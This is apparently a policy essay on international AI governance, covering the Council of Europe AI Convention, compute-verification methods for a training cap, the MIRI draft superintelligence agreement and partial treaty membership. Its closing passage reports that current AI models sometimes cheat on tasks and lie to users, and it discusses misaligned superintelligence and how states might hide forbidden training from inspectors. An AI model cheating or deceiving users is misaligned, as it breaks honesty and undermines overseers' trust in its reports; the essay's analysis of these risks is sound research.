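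The Council of Europe has its own ties to the industry. In 2017 it exchanged letters with Microsoft and other technology companies to set up a partnership on human rights online, which lets them take part in discussions of internet policy. The partnership is useful to an organisation with few engineers, and the companies have no vote on treaties. The partnership is also not evidence that Microsoft shaped the AI Convention, whose weak private-sector clause came mainly from American negotiators.

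Hotels, banks and clinics want different things from a privacy law, so legislators can compare their claims. When three or four companies have nearly all the expertise in AI, legislators have fewer independent people to ask. Corporate influence does not always weaken rules, however. OpenAI, for example, requested a stricter SB 53.

### Why the number of parties misleads

The number of parties is a fair measure of the cybercrime treaty's success, but it can be badly misleading for a treaty on frontier AI. By Pilz and colleagues' figures, the United States and China account for about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity, so a treaty ratified by every other state would cover only about a tenth.

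Suppose forty countries without a frontier developer ratified the AI Convention and applied it fully to companies. A patient in Uruguay could challenge a hospital's use of AI, and a Norwegian employer would have to assess a recruitment tool before buying it. These protections are worthwhile, and most people will encounter AI in such settings. Together, the countries might also persuade developers to change their products, as Italy did with ChatGPT. But they would have no authority over a training run in California or a model that its developer never sold.

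Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind is based in London. Other countries could gain influence by hosting large data centres or making equipment that chip factories need. Their ratifications would then matter because of what happened on their territory, which a count of treaty parties does not reflect.

Concentration may also make regulation easier. Two governments could reach most frontier developers with two laws and a fairly small number of inspectors, whereas the Budapest Convention needed dozens of countries to change their criminal codes before it could reach many offenders. In early 2026 METR could study the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single month, with the companies' consent (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). New practices can also spread quickly in a small group. Altman promised embedded evaluators only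 after Amodei had done so, and about two months later OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations.

This is a good argument about administration, since supervising five companies would probably be easier than supervising five thousand. The political difficulty is greater, however, because the two governments that must consent are rivals.

A deal between two governments would also leave every other country with risks it had no part in assessing. Governments that dismiss the Budapest Convention as a European text would have at least as much reason to resent rules set by the United States and China alone, though they might still prefer those rules to none.

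### Once the weights are public

The case for supervising a few companies depends on those companies keeping control of their models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and train it further. The developer cannot recall the copies or watch how people use them.

The Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the public still received a much better hacking model than before. Someone with enough computing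 power could also try to teach a copy what Moonshot had left out.

On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best open models are still some months behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months when it released V4 in April, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If the gap stays that small, rules that apply only to the leading American companies would keep a dangerous capability from becoming widely available for less than a year.

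Rules for companies can still work before a model's weights are published. Moonshot alone held the weights for at least twelve days after the launch, when the Chinese government could have required tests or forbidden their release. Developers can also decide against publication, as Alibaba did in November with Qwen4-Max. Control over open-weight models therefore depends heavily on one government acting before the release date.

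Open weights also solve part of the problem evaluators have at Anthropic and OpenAI. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, points out that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights. A laboratory in Nairobi can examine Kimi K3.1 Pro without Moonshot's permission and publish everything it finds. It still cannot see the training data or any stronger model that Moonshot has not released.

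After an open model is published, the older treaties become more useful again. Many people run the model, most of them ordinary, and if one of them uses it for hacking, police can seek the records of the company that rented out the computers. This is adequate for crimes that a society can absorb and punish afterwards, but it would not help against a model that could let a single user cause a catastrophe.

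## Checking compliance: questionnaires and proposed AI verification

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would want to know whether the others were complying. The Council of Europe's treaties check compliance mostly through questionnaires, reports and committees, which suits agreements that few governments have much reason to violate. A cap on the training of powerful models would need stronger checks. Researchers have proposed many, but most of the technical ones are not yet developed enough for a rival state to rely on.

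### Committees and questionnaires

Article 46 of the Budapest Convention requires the parties to consult one another periodically about how the treaty is working. They do this in the Cybercrime Convention Committee, which issues guidance notes and carries out assessments. For each assessment, the committee picks a few articles, sends every party the same questionnaire, compares the replies and adopts a report with recommendations. In 2014 it found that replies to requests for legal assistance typically took six to 24 months, and that investigators often gave up. The committee can record that a country's law falls short, but it cannot fine the country or inspect its police stations.

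Convention 108's committee has less authority. Under the 1981 text, it can propose improvements and, if a party asks, give an opinion on how to apply the treaty. It has no mandate to review a party's record. Once in force, Convention 108+ would require each party to let the committee evaluate how effective its measures are, and the committee could recommend changes to a party that was not complying. The committee would also assess a candidate's level of data protection before it joined.

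The AI Convention relies on self-reporting. Article 24 requires each party to report to the Conference of the Parties on what it has done about AI in public bodies and private companies. The first report is due within two years of joining, and others must follow periodically. The Conference will decide what form the reports take. No report is due yet because the treaty has not taken effect.

These methods seem weak but are often good enough, because statutes are public and a state knows when its request for evidence goes unanswered. Questionnaires miss secret conduct, since a security service that illegally collects phone records is unlikely to report itself. Such conduct can seriously harm the people affected, but it rarely gives the offending state an advantage that the other parties feel they must match.

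### What a cap on training would change

A state could break a cap on training inside a building that looks like a warehouse. Foreigners could not detect the breach by reading a statute or by noticing that a request had gone unanswered. The trained model could also be moved easily. The weights of a frontier model can run to terabytes, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That size may make a theft easier to notice, but a few disks can hold the whole model. Inspectors who shut down a data centre after a forbidden run might find that its staff had already copied the model elsewhere.

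A government that cheated on an AI cap could gain a lasting military or commercial lead, so the threat of later retaliation might not deter it. The cap would therefore depend on verification that works even when a government is trying to hide violations.

Negotiators have faced determined cheats before, in arms control, where physical measurements helped them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and any trained expert could repeat the measurement and get the same answer. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who recount this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, see no comparable test for AI.

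Ansari points out that AI chips, unlike nuclear material, are not radioactive, so a lorry full of them can pass a checkpoint that would stop a small amount of plutonium. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes. Chips and data centres are the only inputs that take up much physical space, and research needs relatively few chips. Most verification plans still concentrate on chips because the alternatives are even harder to monitor.

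### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of the most detailed plans, based on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts. It covers work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for months. Owners would declare their chips and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have to make four checks, of which a cheat would need to defeat only the weakest. They would confirm that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there were no undeclared data centres.

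Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm all four points.

**Security features inside the chips.** Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. That software could record every job and sign the record with a secret key built into the chip, so that an inspector could learn which code and data produced a model without seeing either. This would expose a false declaration, or a second job hidden in a declared data centre. To cover undeclared sites, manufacturers would have to make chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. These measures fail if the owner breaks the chip's security, and researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features in leading companies' products. Simple versions of these features are already on sale, but Baker and colleagues doubt that they would withstand a determined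 state.

**Network taps** are separate devices that read a sample of the data passing between chips. Training a large model makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, so traffic that does not fit the declared job could reveal a hidden one. Taps can be added to existing equipment, but the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign hardware packaged with the chips. Taps also reveal little about encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler variant, which records a timestamped digital fingerprint of everything entering and leaving a data centre. An inspector could later ask the owner to show that declared work accounts for all of it. This variant would not detect undeclared data centres.

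Inspectors could use power meters and other sensors to check a data centre's declared jobs. If the centre uses far more electricity than those jobs need, it is probably doing something else as well. Inspectors would also rerun random parts of the declared training on a separate cluster to see whether they got the same results. Together, these checks would catch a large diversion of computing power but miss one within the margin of error. An owner might also invent records of training that never happened and still pass the spot checks, a problem researchers have not fully solved. Precise readings might require a sensor for every chip, which means millions of sensors. To find undeclared sites, inspectors would have to track random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction.

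Whistleblower programmes could help expose secret AI projects, because these projects need staff and some of them may object. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Inspectors could meet employees privately at regular intervals, protect their anonymity and offer rewards. An employee could reveal any kind of breach, including a hidden site. Governments could set up these programmes quickly, but they would miss a project run by a small, loyal and closely watched team.

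**Interviews.** Inspectors could also question staff who do not intend to reveal anything, and look for contradictions in their answers. Interviews are about as ready for use as whistleblower programmes and have the same weakness, since a few well-rehearsed people can give consistent false answers. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

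**National intelligence.** Governments can detect violations without the suspected state's consent by spying, hacking and intercepting messages. They already do all three, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. However, sharing the evidence may expose its source, so other parties may have to take the accusation on trust.

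Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, which seems slightly overstated. Even if some chips need a licence to work, inspectors would still have to find the older ones that don't, probably with help from informants and satellites. The three layers that rely on people could all fail against the same small team, and AI may make such teams smaller by doing more of the engineering. Still, anyone cheating would have to defeat several checks at once, and each attempt to get round a technical check would involve more people who might reveal it.

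### How long, and how much

Ansari rates 20 hardware methods by readiness. An earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), gives rough time estimates for many of the same methods.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips at declared sites | Under a year | Deployable now |
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Under a year | Near-term |
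| Chips prove their location by how fast they answer signals | 2–4 years | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant versions need research |
| Sealed guard processor beside each chip | Under 2 years to design and test | Needs research |
| Repeating parts of declared training | Needs a data centre both sides trust, "a tall order" | Needs research |
| Secure meter inside the chip | At least 2 years | Needs research |

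The verification methods that are ready require people to enter buildings, and it will be years before a state can prove its compliance remotely, without admitting foreigners. Ansari finds that, across his whole list, the methods a treaty between many states would need most are generally the least mature.

Cost estimates are patchy, and Ansari does not try to price the whole system. He cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for software that locates chips by timing their replies. Circuits that shut down an unlicensed chip would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022. Baker and colleagues calculate that if chips turned out to be insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on the guard processor.

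Time may be the more serious constraint. Ansari cites an estimate that secure features inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have them. Even if work had begun when his paper appeared in April 2026, the features would not be widespread until sometime between late 2031 and 2034. A few governments can impose such features now because very few companies make advanced chips. He expects this ability to fade between about 2032 and 2036, as other countries learn to make chips and developers learn to train models across many small sites.

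Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because they think access can often make up for missing technology. One of their more promising ideas is to slow the connections between chips. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The chips could still run models that answer users' written questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code.

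The slow links might prevent the chips from handling images and video. The limit could also become outdated quickly. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards, but inspectors would have to keep tightening the limit as the methods improved.

### A suspected data centre

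Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that neither will train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each declares its data centres and admits inspectors. A year later, analysts in State A notice large cooling towers beside a fairly small building at an undeclared site in State B.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider satellite images reliable for identifying data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, because ordinary buildings of that size rarely need as much cooling. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis, in which software recognised every data centre above that level in its sample and missed all four below it.

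State A wants to know how much damage such a site could do. An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10,000 of them would take about nine and a half months to reach the cap. A site with 100,000 chips would take about a month, and one with 1,000 would take almost eight years. So at first, the sites that satellites miss are too small to matter much.

That would change as training became more efficient. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, two years from now 1,000 hidden H100s could train a model to match one trained at today's cap in under three months. Even if the two states lowered the cap to keep pace, State A would then have to look for a building with cooling equipment like a hotel's. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of a verification system do. Some proposals, including a draft agreement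 to prevent superintelligence, would monitor clusters far smaller than satellites can find.

State A next asks whether State B could have obtained the chips secretly. Public research by Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. That would be enough to fill a hundred sites of this size, so State A cannot use the records to rule out that State B obtained chips secretly.

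New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart therefore consider tracking chips from the factory more reliable than searching for secret data centres. If the two states had begun tracking before most of State B's chips were made, State A would have much less reason to worry.

Electricity records might help, if State B agreed to share them, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night, just as AI data centres do. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some using up to 500 megawatts. When State A asks for an explanation, State B says that the building is a cryptocurrency mine and cites the owner's privacy.

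If the treaty allows inspections at short notice, State A can demand one. State B may refuse, but the treaty can make refusal itself a breach, which is how nuclear inspectors often treat it. If State B lets the inspectors in, they can quickly tell AI chips from cryptocurrency-mining machines. Finding a real cryptocurrency mine would resolve State A's suspicion, although State B might resent the accusation and respond with its own.

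If the inspectors find AI chips, they have proved that State B hid a data centre but not that it broke the cap. State B might say that it used the chips to forecast the weather. The site has no taps or power sensors because State B never declared it, and State B controls any logs. State A would have to decide how to respond to incomplete evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification and moving on to closer inspection, a temporary shutdown of the chips or limited penalties.

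All this assumes that satellites can see State B's cooling towers. If a government conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that underwater data centres would be much harder to use than underground sites or disguised factories, and that outsiders would have their best chance of spotting them during construction. To find a well-hidden site on land, State A would depend heavily on an engineer revealing it or its spies intercepting a message.

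### Secrets and measurements

An honest state might also object to inspection. Scher and Thiergart warn that the code and weights of future models could be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the locations of its nuclear weapons. A network tap built by a rival could also be used to spy. Companies have similar fears. Anthropic, for example, would not show a British parliamentary committee the full version of a report by evaluators Anthropic had invited.

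Baker and colleagues have a sensible answer to part of this. Both states would agree on one simple, public design for the monitoring devices and take apart random samples to check that nothing had been added. They would run sensitive tests on a jointly guarded cluster, where the inspecting state would operate the machines and the inspected state would control the room and make sure that little more than a pass or fail came out. Britain's AI Security Institute has already tried confidential testing with Anthropic in a small, voluntary pilot using security features in existing chips, but the two parties were on good terms.

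Military work is harder to accommodate. A government may use the same data centre for a weapons programme and a civilian model, and it would be reluctant to let a rival measure even the centre's electricity use. If the treaty exempted military sites, as the AI Convention exempts defence, a state could move the forbidden training there.

Inspectors would also have to agree on what they were measuring. Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's danger, and Baker and colleagues say that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model functions from its internal calculations, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. The inspectors who measured neutrons knew which missile each reading indicated, whereas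 two governments could agree on every number in a model's test results and still disagree about whether it was safe to build.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Supporters of an early AI treaty can reply that states need not wait for perfect verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Nearly every country has joined, although the treaty has never had inspectors. No government now openly claims a right to such weapons, and a leader who wanted them would have to violate the treaty as well as conceal a laboratory. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, a method much like the Council of Europe's questionnaires. An AI treaty could begin the same way and establish a norm while engineers worked on the sensors.

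The same convention also shows the risk of relying on promises. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, joined it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. When the United States asked what had happened, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

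This history is also a reason to expect less from whistleblowers. The Soviet programme had far more staff than any AI laboratory lists as contributors to a model, yet it stayed largely hidden for 14 years after the convention took effect. The Soviet Union was unusually closed, and information would probably leak sooner from a company in California. But the government most likely to break an AI treaty may also be the best at keeping its employees quiet.

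The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention struggled to add verification later. They spent years negotiating a protocol on inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets. AI developers would raise the same objection. Verification also does not guarantee that a treaty will last. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and provided for inspections, expired in February 2026.

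The biological weapons treaty worked as well as it did partly because many governments saw little military use for the weapons. The United States had renounced its own in 1969, before the treaty existed. Unverified promises may therefore be worth having for uses of AI that governments do not much want, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet example is more relevant to a cap on training, which would require governments to give up something they want very much.

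A treaty could still begin with checks that are feasible within about a year, such as a register of chips and visits to declared data centres. These would not catch a well-hidden site. But inspectors may later have to find any chip sold before tracking begins, so starting a register early would do more good than waiting for a better one.

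## Partial membership: denial-of-service attacks and a draft superintelligence agreement

Most treaties don't include every state, and inspectors have no right to enter the states that stay out. The Budapest Convention did some good with few members, but it also seems to have pushed denial-of-service attacks towards countries that had not joined. People who want to halt the most advanced AI development think a treaty with similar results would not be enough, because a single developer outside it could cause the disaster they fear. Whether they are right depends on how much dangerous work would move to countries outside the treaty and whether developers there could build the most advanced AI.

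### Attacks on 106 countries

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, someone uses many computers to flood a website or network with traffic until ordinary users cannot reach it. Banks and telecoms companies are frequent targets, and some attackers demand money to stop. Article 5 of the Budapest Convention makes such attacks a crime. In *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, Hui, Kim and Wang (2017) tested whether countries suffered fewer attacks once they began to enforce the convention.

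Hui and colleagues' records cover attacks on computers in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. The attackers had forged random return addresses, so the victims' computers sent replies to unrelated computers across the internet. Researchers can collect some of these replies and use them to identify the victims. The team measured the number of attacked addresses in each country relative to the number of computers online there.

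They then compared each country before and after it started enforcing the convention, using the other countries to account for daily worldwide changes. They also accounted for each country's own trend and changes in income, unemployment, internet use, quality of government and domestic cybercrime law. Over the period, 23 of the 106 countries enforced the convention.

Enforcing the convention was associated with a fall of at least 11.8 per cent in denial-of-service attacks. HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hui works, reports a fall of up to 68.7 per cent in countries that enforced the whole convention. The researchers estimate that enforcement could have protected 96 computers per country per day.

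The evidence that attacks fell is stronger than the evidence for any particular figure, because the size of the effect varies a good deal with the method and the year. In 2004, when the convention had just entered into force, the few countries enforcing it had about 28 per cent more attacks than the model would otherwise predict. By 2008, enforcing countries had about 34 per cent fewer. Another test, comparing countries that began enforcement in 2006 with countries that never did, found a fall of about 44 per cent.

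Twelve of the 23 countries had joined with reservations, which exempt a state from part of a treaty. According to HKUST, attacks did not fall in these countries, and one reservation, to Article 29, was particularly revealing. Article 29 of the convention, which the Council of Europe (2001) opened for signature in Budapest, requires a party to quickly preserve data for another party's investigation even if the act under investigation is not a crime under its own law. A party may reserve the right to refuse if it expects the later request for evidence to fail because the act is not a crime under its law.

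Hui and colleagues infer from this that attackers worry about police forces working together. That is plausible, but the reservation cannot have protected these attackers directly, because it does not apply to the offences in Articles 2 to 11, which include denial-of-service attacks. Attackers may have noticed that the countries that made the reservation were generally reluctant to help foreign police, or those countries may have differed in some other way.

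The AI Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) allows only one reservation, for federal states, while the Budapest Convention permits nine. But Article 3 of the AI Convention lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, so a government hardly needs a reservation to avoid the convention's most demanding duties.

### Where the attacks went

The convention also appears to have displaced some attacks to countries where it did not apply. HKUST reports that attacks increased in countries that were not enforcing it. In one of Hui and colleagues' models, a non-enforcing country had more attacks when more of its network connections ran to enforcing countries, while an enforcing country had fewer.

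Posts collected from a hackers' forum suggest how this might happen. One user in Eastern Europe asked about extorting money from businesses and mentioned that local cybercrime laws were lax. Another explained that police could not obtain records if the attacker's traffic passed through a country that did not co-operate with theirs. Others thought the police would never bother. Most of the posts date from after the attacks in the study, and forum users may boast, but some hackers evidently did compare countries' laws.

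None of this proves that the convention caused the fall. Governments chose when to join, and those that joined may also have been hiring better investigators at the time. The data include only attacks with forged random addresses, so an attacker who switched to another method would look like one who had stopped.

The data also give the location of the victims rather than the attackers. In an earlier working paper, *Cyber Attacks*, Wang and Kim (2009) studied where attacks came from. Using data on 62 countries from 2003 to 2007, they found that joining the convention reduced attacks originating in a country by about 16 to 25 per cent. This supports the later result, although Wang and Kim worked on both studies.

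According to Sim's profile of Wang for Singapore Management University, legislation seems to deter hackers less when they are taking over computers to build capacity for larger attacks, so the most ambitious attackers may be the hardest to deter.

It is also unclear whether attacks fell worldwide. HKUST reports that the researchers think piecemeal enforcement would have an "ambiguous at best" effect on cybercrime. Suppose member countries face 100 fewer attacks a day, but attackers redirect 60 of those to non-members. The worldwide total still falls by 40 a day. The treaty increases total harm only if the redirected attacks do much more damage than the original ones, as they could if the new victims are poorly defended.

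Displacement can also persuade outsiders to join, since they suffer more attacks as their neighbours tighten enforcement. Fewer places lack a suitable law now than in 2008. CADE reports that 134 states had offences largely in line with the Budapest Convention by December 2025, up from the 106 that the Council of Europe counted in February 2020. The Council now lists only 12 states as having no such provisions or supplying no information. The convention could therefore start small and improve as it grew.

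### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wanted a treaty that allowed no exceptions. They published their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

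The proposal uses "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty text defines it as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The draft would halt progress towards such systems until developers could build them safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could authorise exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

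The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would also ban more than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only approved techniques. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The ban would have covered some models of its time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit lower to leave a margin for better algorithms, but that margin may already be gone. They cite an older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model trained a year later with 10²⁴ operations would match DeepSeek-V3.

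Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into declared sites, or place the existing site under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level that requires approval, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the level that is banned. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the first level but would struggle to reach the second.

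The draft also prohibits research that would make AI more capable in general. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their own plan but consider it necessary. Without it, they argue, better algorithms would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit others. Each could veto decisions, and amendments would take effect once the Council agreed. Other members could only make recommendations. The treaty could therefore change much faster than the AI Convention, which can be amended only if every party accepts. But this would mean asking most of the world to accept rules that two governments could rewrite.

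### States that do not sign

A country that stays outside the Budapest Convention misses its benefits and has no duties under it. Under the draft superintelligence agreement, by contrast, members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member states, under monitoring. Members could also spy on outsiders to look for forbidden projects.

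If sanctions and diplomacy failed, Article XII would allow members to sabotage an outsider's AI development, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military action. The force would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the attacker would have to explain publicly what would make it stop. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer virus and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents. Other members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it, so that state could still regard the strike as an act of war.

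Scher and colleagues think measures like these are necessary because a treaty that binds only cautious governments would only delay the danger. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. Under a deal between the United States and China alone, the next competitor might take a couple of years to reach today's frontier. They note that India, Pakistan and Israel obtained nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. The world has survived those failures, but they do not expect it to survive a single misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests.

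On this view, ordinary harmonisation would be too weak. If fifty countries made it a crime to build superintelligence, a developer could move to a fifty-first, and prosecutors could do little after the disaster. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, likewise doubt that rules on how people use AI are enough. They propose controlling chips through export rules, tracking and built-in limits, to make forbidden training practically impossible as well as illegal.

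Even so, Scher and colleagues do not claim that every government must sign, though their plan does depend on keeping every outsider away from the frontier of AI development. They believe a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring in most other developers and suppress the rest.

### Leaving the agreement

A member that leaves becomes an outsider too, possibly one with a large stock of chips. The AI Convention makes leaving easy. Under Article 35, a government may give notice at any time without giving a reason, and its obligations end on the first day of the month after three months have passed. If it gave notice on 10 January, its obligations would end on 1 May. The Budapest Convention has the same rule.

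This is reasonable for treaties of their kind. If Norway left the AI Convention, people there might lose some protection against unfair decisions, but a later government could restore it. Even a rapid departure would not give Norway a decisive advantage over the remaining members.

Under the draft superintelligence agreement, a state may withdraw only if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and it must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go further than the withdrawal rules they found in past treaties.

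The rule on hardware matters more than the length of notice, because a state that kept 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours at the speeds used in the example of the suspected data centre. But a government that thought its supreme interests were at stake would be unlikely to surrender its chips if it was leaving the agreement in order to use them.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July workshop paper, Finke (2026) assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap training compute, but that some capable states remain outside the agreement. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years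 or end it.

None of the eight arms-control and environmental agreements or treaty families that Finke examined specifies what would show that it had achieved its purpose and could end. Their exit terms deal mainly with states that want to leave early. An AI agreement needs to address both early withdrawal and the conditions for ending, because its members would be giving up large economic benefits and would want to know when they could have them.

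Finke recommends only four months' notice for early withdrawal, again in extraordinary circumstances. The paper's scenario is an outsider that has acquired enough chips to train a model at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. No frontier data centre has so far been built in less than about four months, so a member would still have time to leave and stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause.

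Finke's shorter period protects members against outsiders, while the twelve months in MIRI's draft protect them against one another. The shorter period also shows how a single outsider could damage the agreement without building anything dangerous. If one large member left because of the outsider's new data centre, the others might feel they had to follow.

### Would one outsider defeat the treaty?

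Suppose five AI developers each have a 2 per cent chance, an invented figure, of causing a global disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five avoid disaster is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6 per cent.

A treaty that removed the risk from four of the developers would reduce the total risk to 2 per cent, even if the fifth remained unconstrained. So a treaty can still be useful when one developer stays outside it. The result changes if the outsider attracts the work that the others have stopped.

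| Situation | Outsider's chance of causing disaster | Total chance |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty, all five at 2% | 2% | 9.6% |
| Treaty removes the risk from four | 2% | 2% |
| The same, but some work moves to the outsider | 5% | 5% |
| The same, but much more work moves | 12% | 12% |
| Treaty only halves the risk from four | 2% | 5.9% |
| Treaty removes the risk from four and keeps the outsider from the frontier | 0.2% | 0.2% |

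The treaty does more harm than good only if the outsider's risk rises above 9.6 per cent, almost five times its original level. That could happen if the most reckless researchers and investors all moved there, or if the outsider took fewer precautions than the developers it replaced.

But moving a frontier laboratory is much harder than choosing a new target for a denial-of-service attack, because the developer needs chips, electricity and rare skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to make them. Members that controlled these supplies could slow an outsider considerably. The outsider might also slow down on its own if it had been copying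 the leaders' methods.

The effect of a country's refusal to join depends heavily on which country it is. If the United States or China refused, it would already have most of what it needed to build superintelligence, and the treaty would probably fail. A country with no large data centres and no chip industry poses far less danger in the near term. It could become more capable, however, as algorithms became more efficient, as published models spread, or if experts emigrated there.

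Assuming that the risks are independent also makes the treaty look more effective. Suppose all five developers rely on the same safety method, and a hidden flaw would cause all of them to fail or none. The total chance of disaster would be 2 per cent with or without the treaty, so binding four developers would not reduce it.

The benefit also shrinks with time. If each developer's 2 per cent risk is yearly, the chance of disaster over ten years is about 64 per cent with five developers and 18 per cent with one. Binding four of the five would greatly reduce the risk, but the remaining risk would keep accumulating unless someone used the time to make AI safer.

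MIRI's researchers would reject the starting figure, because they think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would very probably be fatal. If each developer had a 90 per cent chance of causing disaster, a treaty that bound four and left one out would reduce the total risk from almost 100 per cent to 90, so one capable outsider would come close to defeating it. Much of the disagreement about partial membership therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous the technology is.

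### The dispute over the stakes

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify their agreement. Engineers shape an AI model's goals only indirectly, through training, and nobody can yet inspect a model and reliably predict how it will behave in a new situation. Current models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. If AI systems began to automate AI research, their abilities might grow within months, and people might have no chance to correct a mistake.

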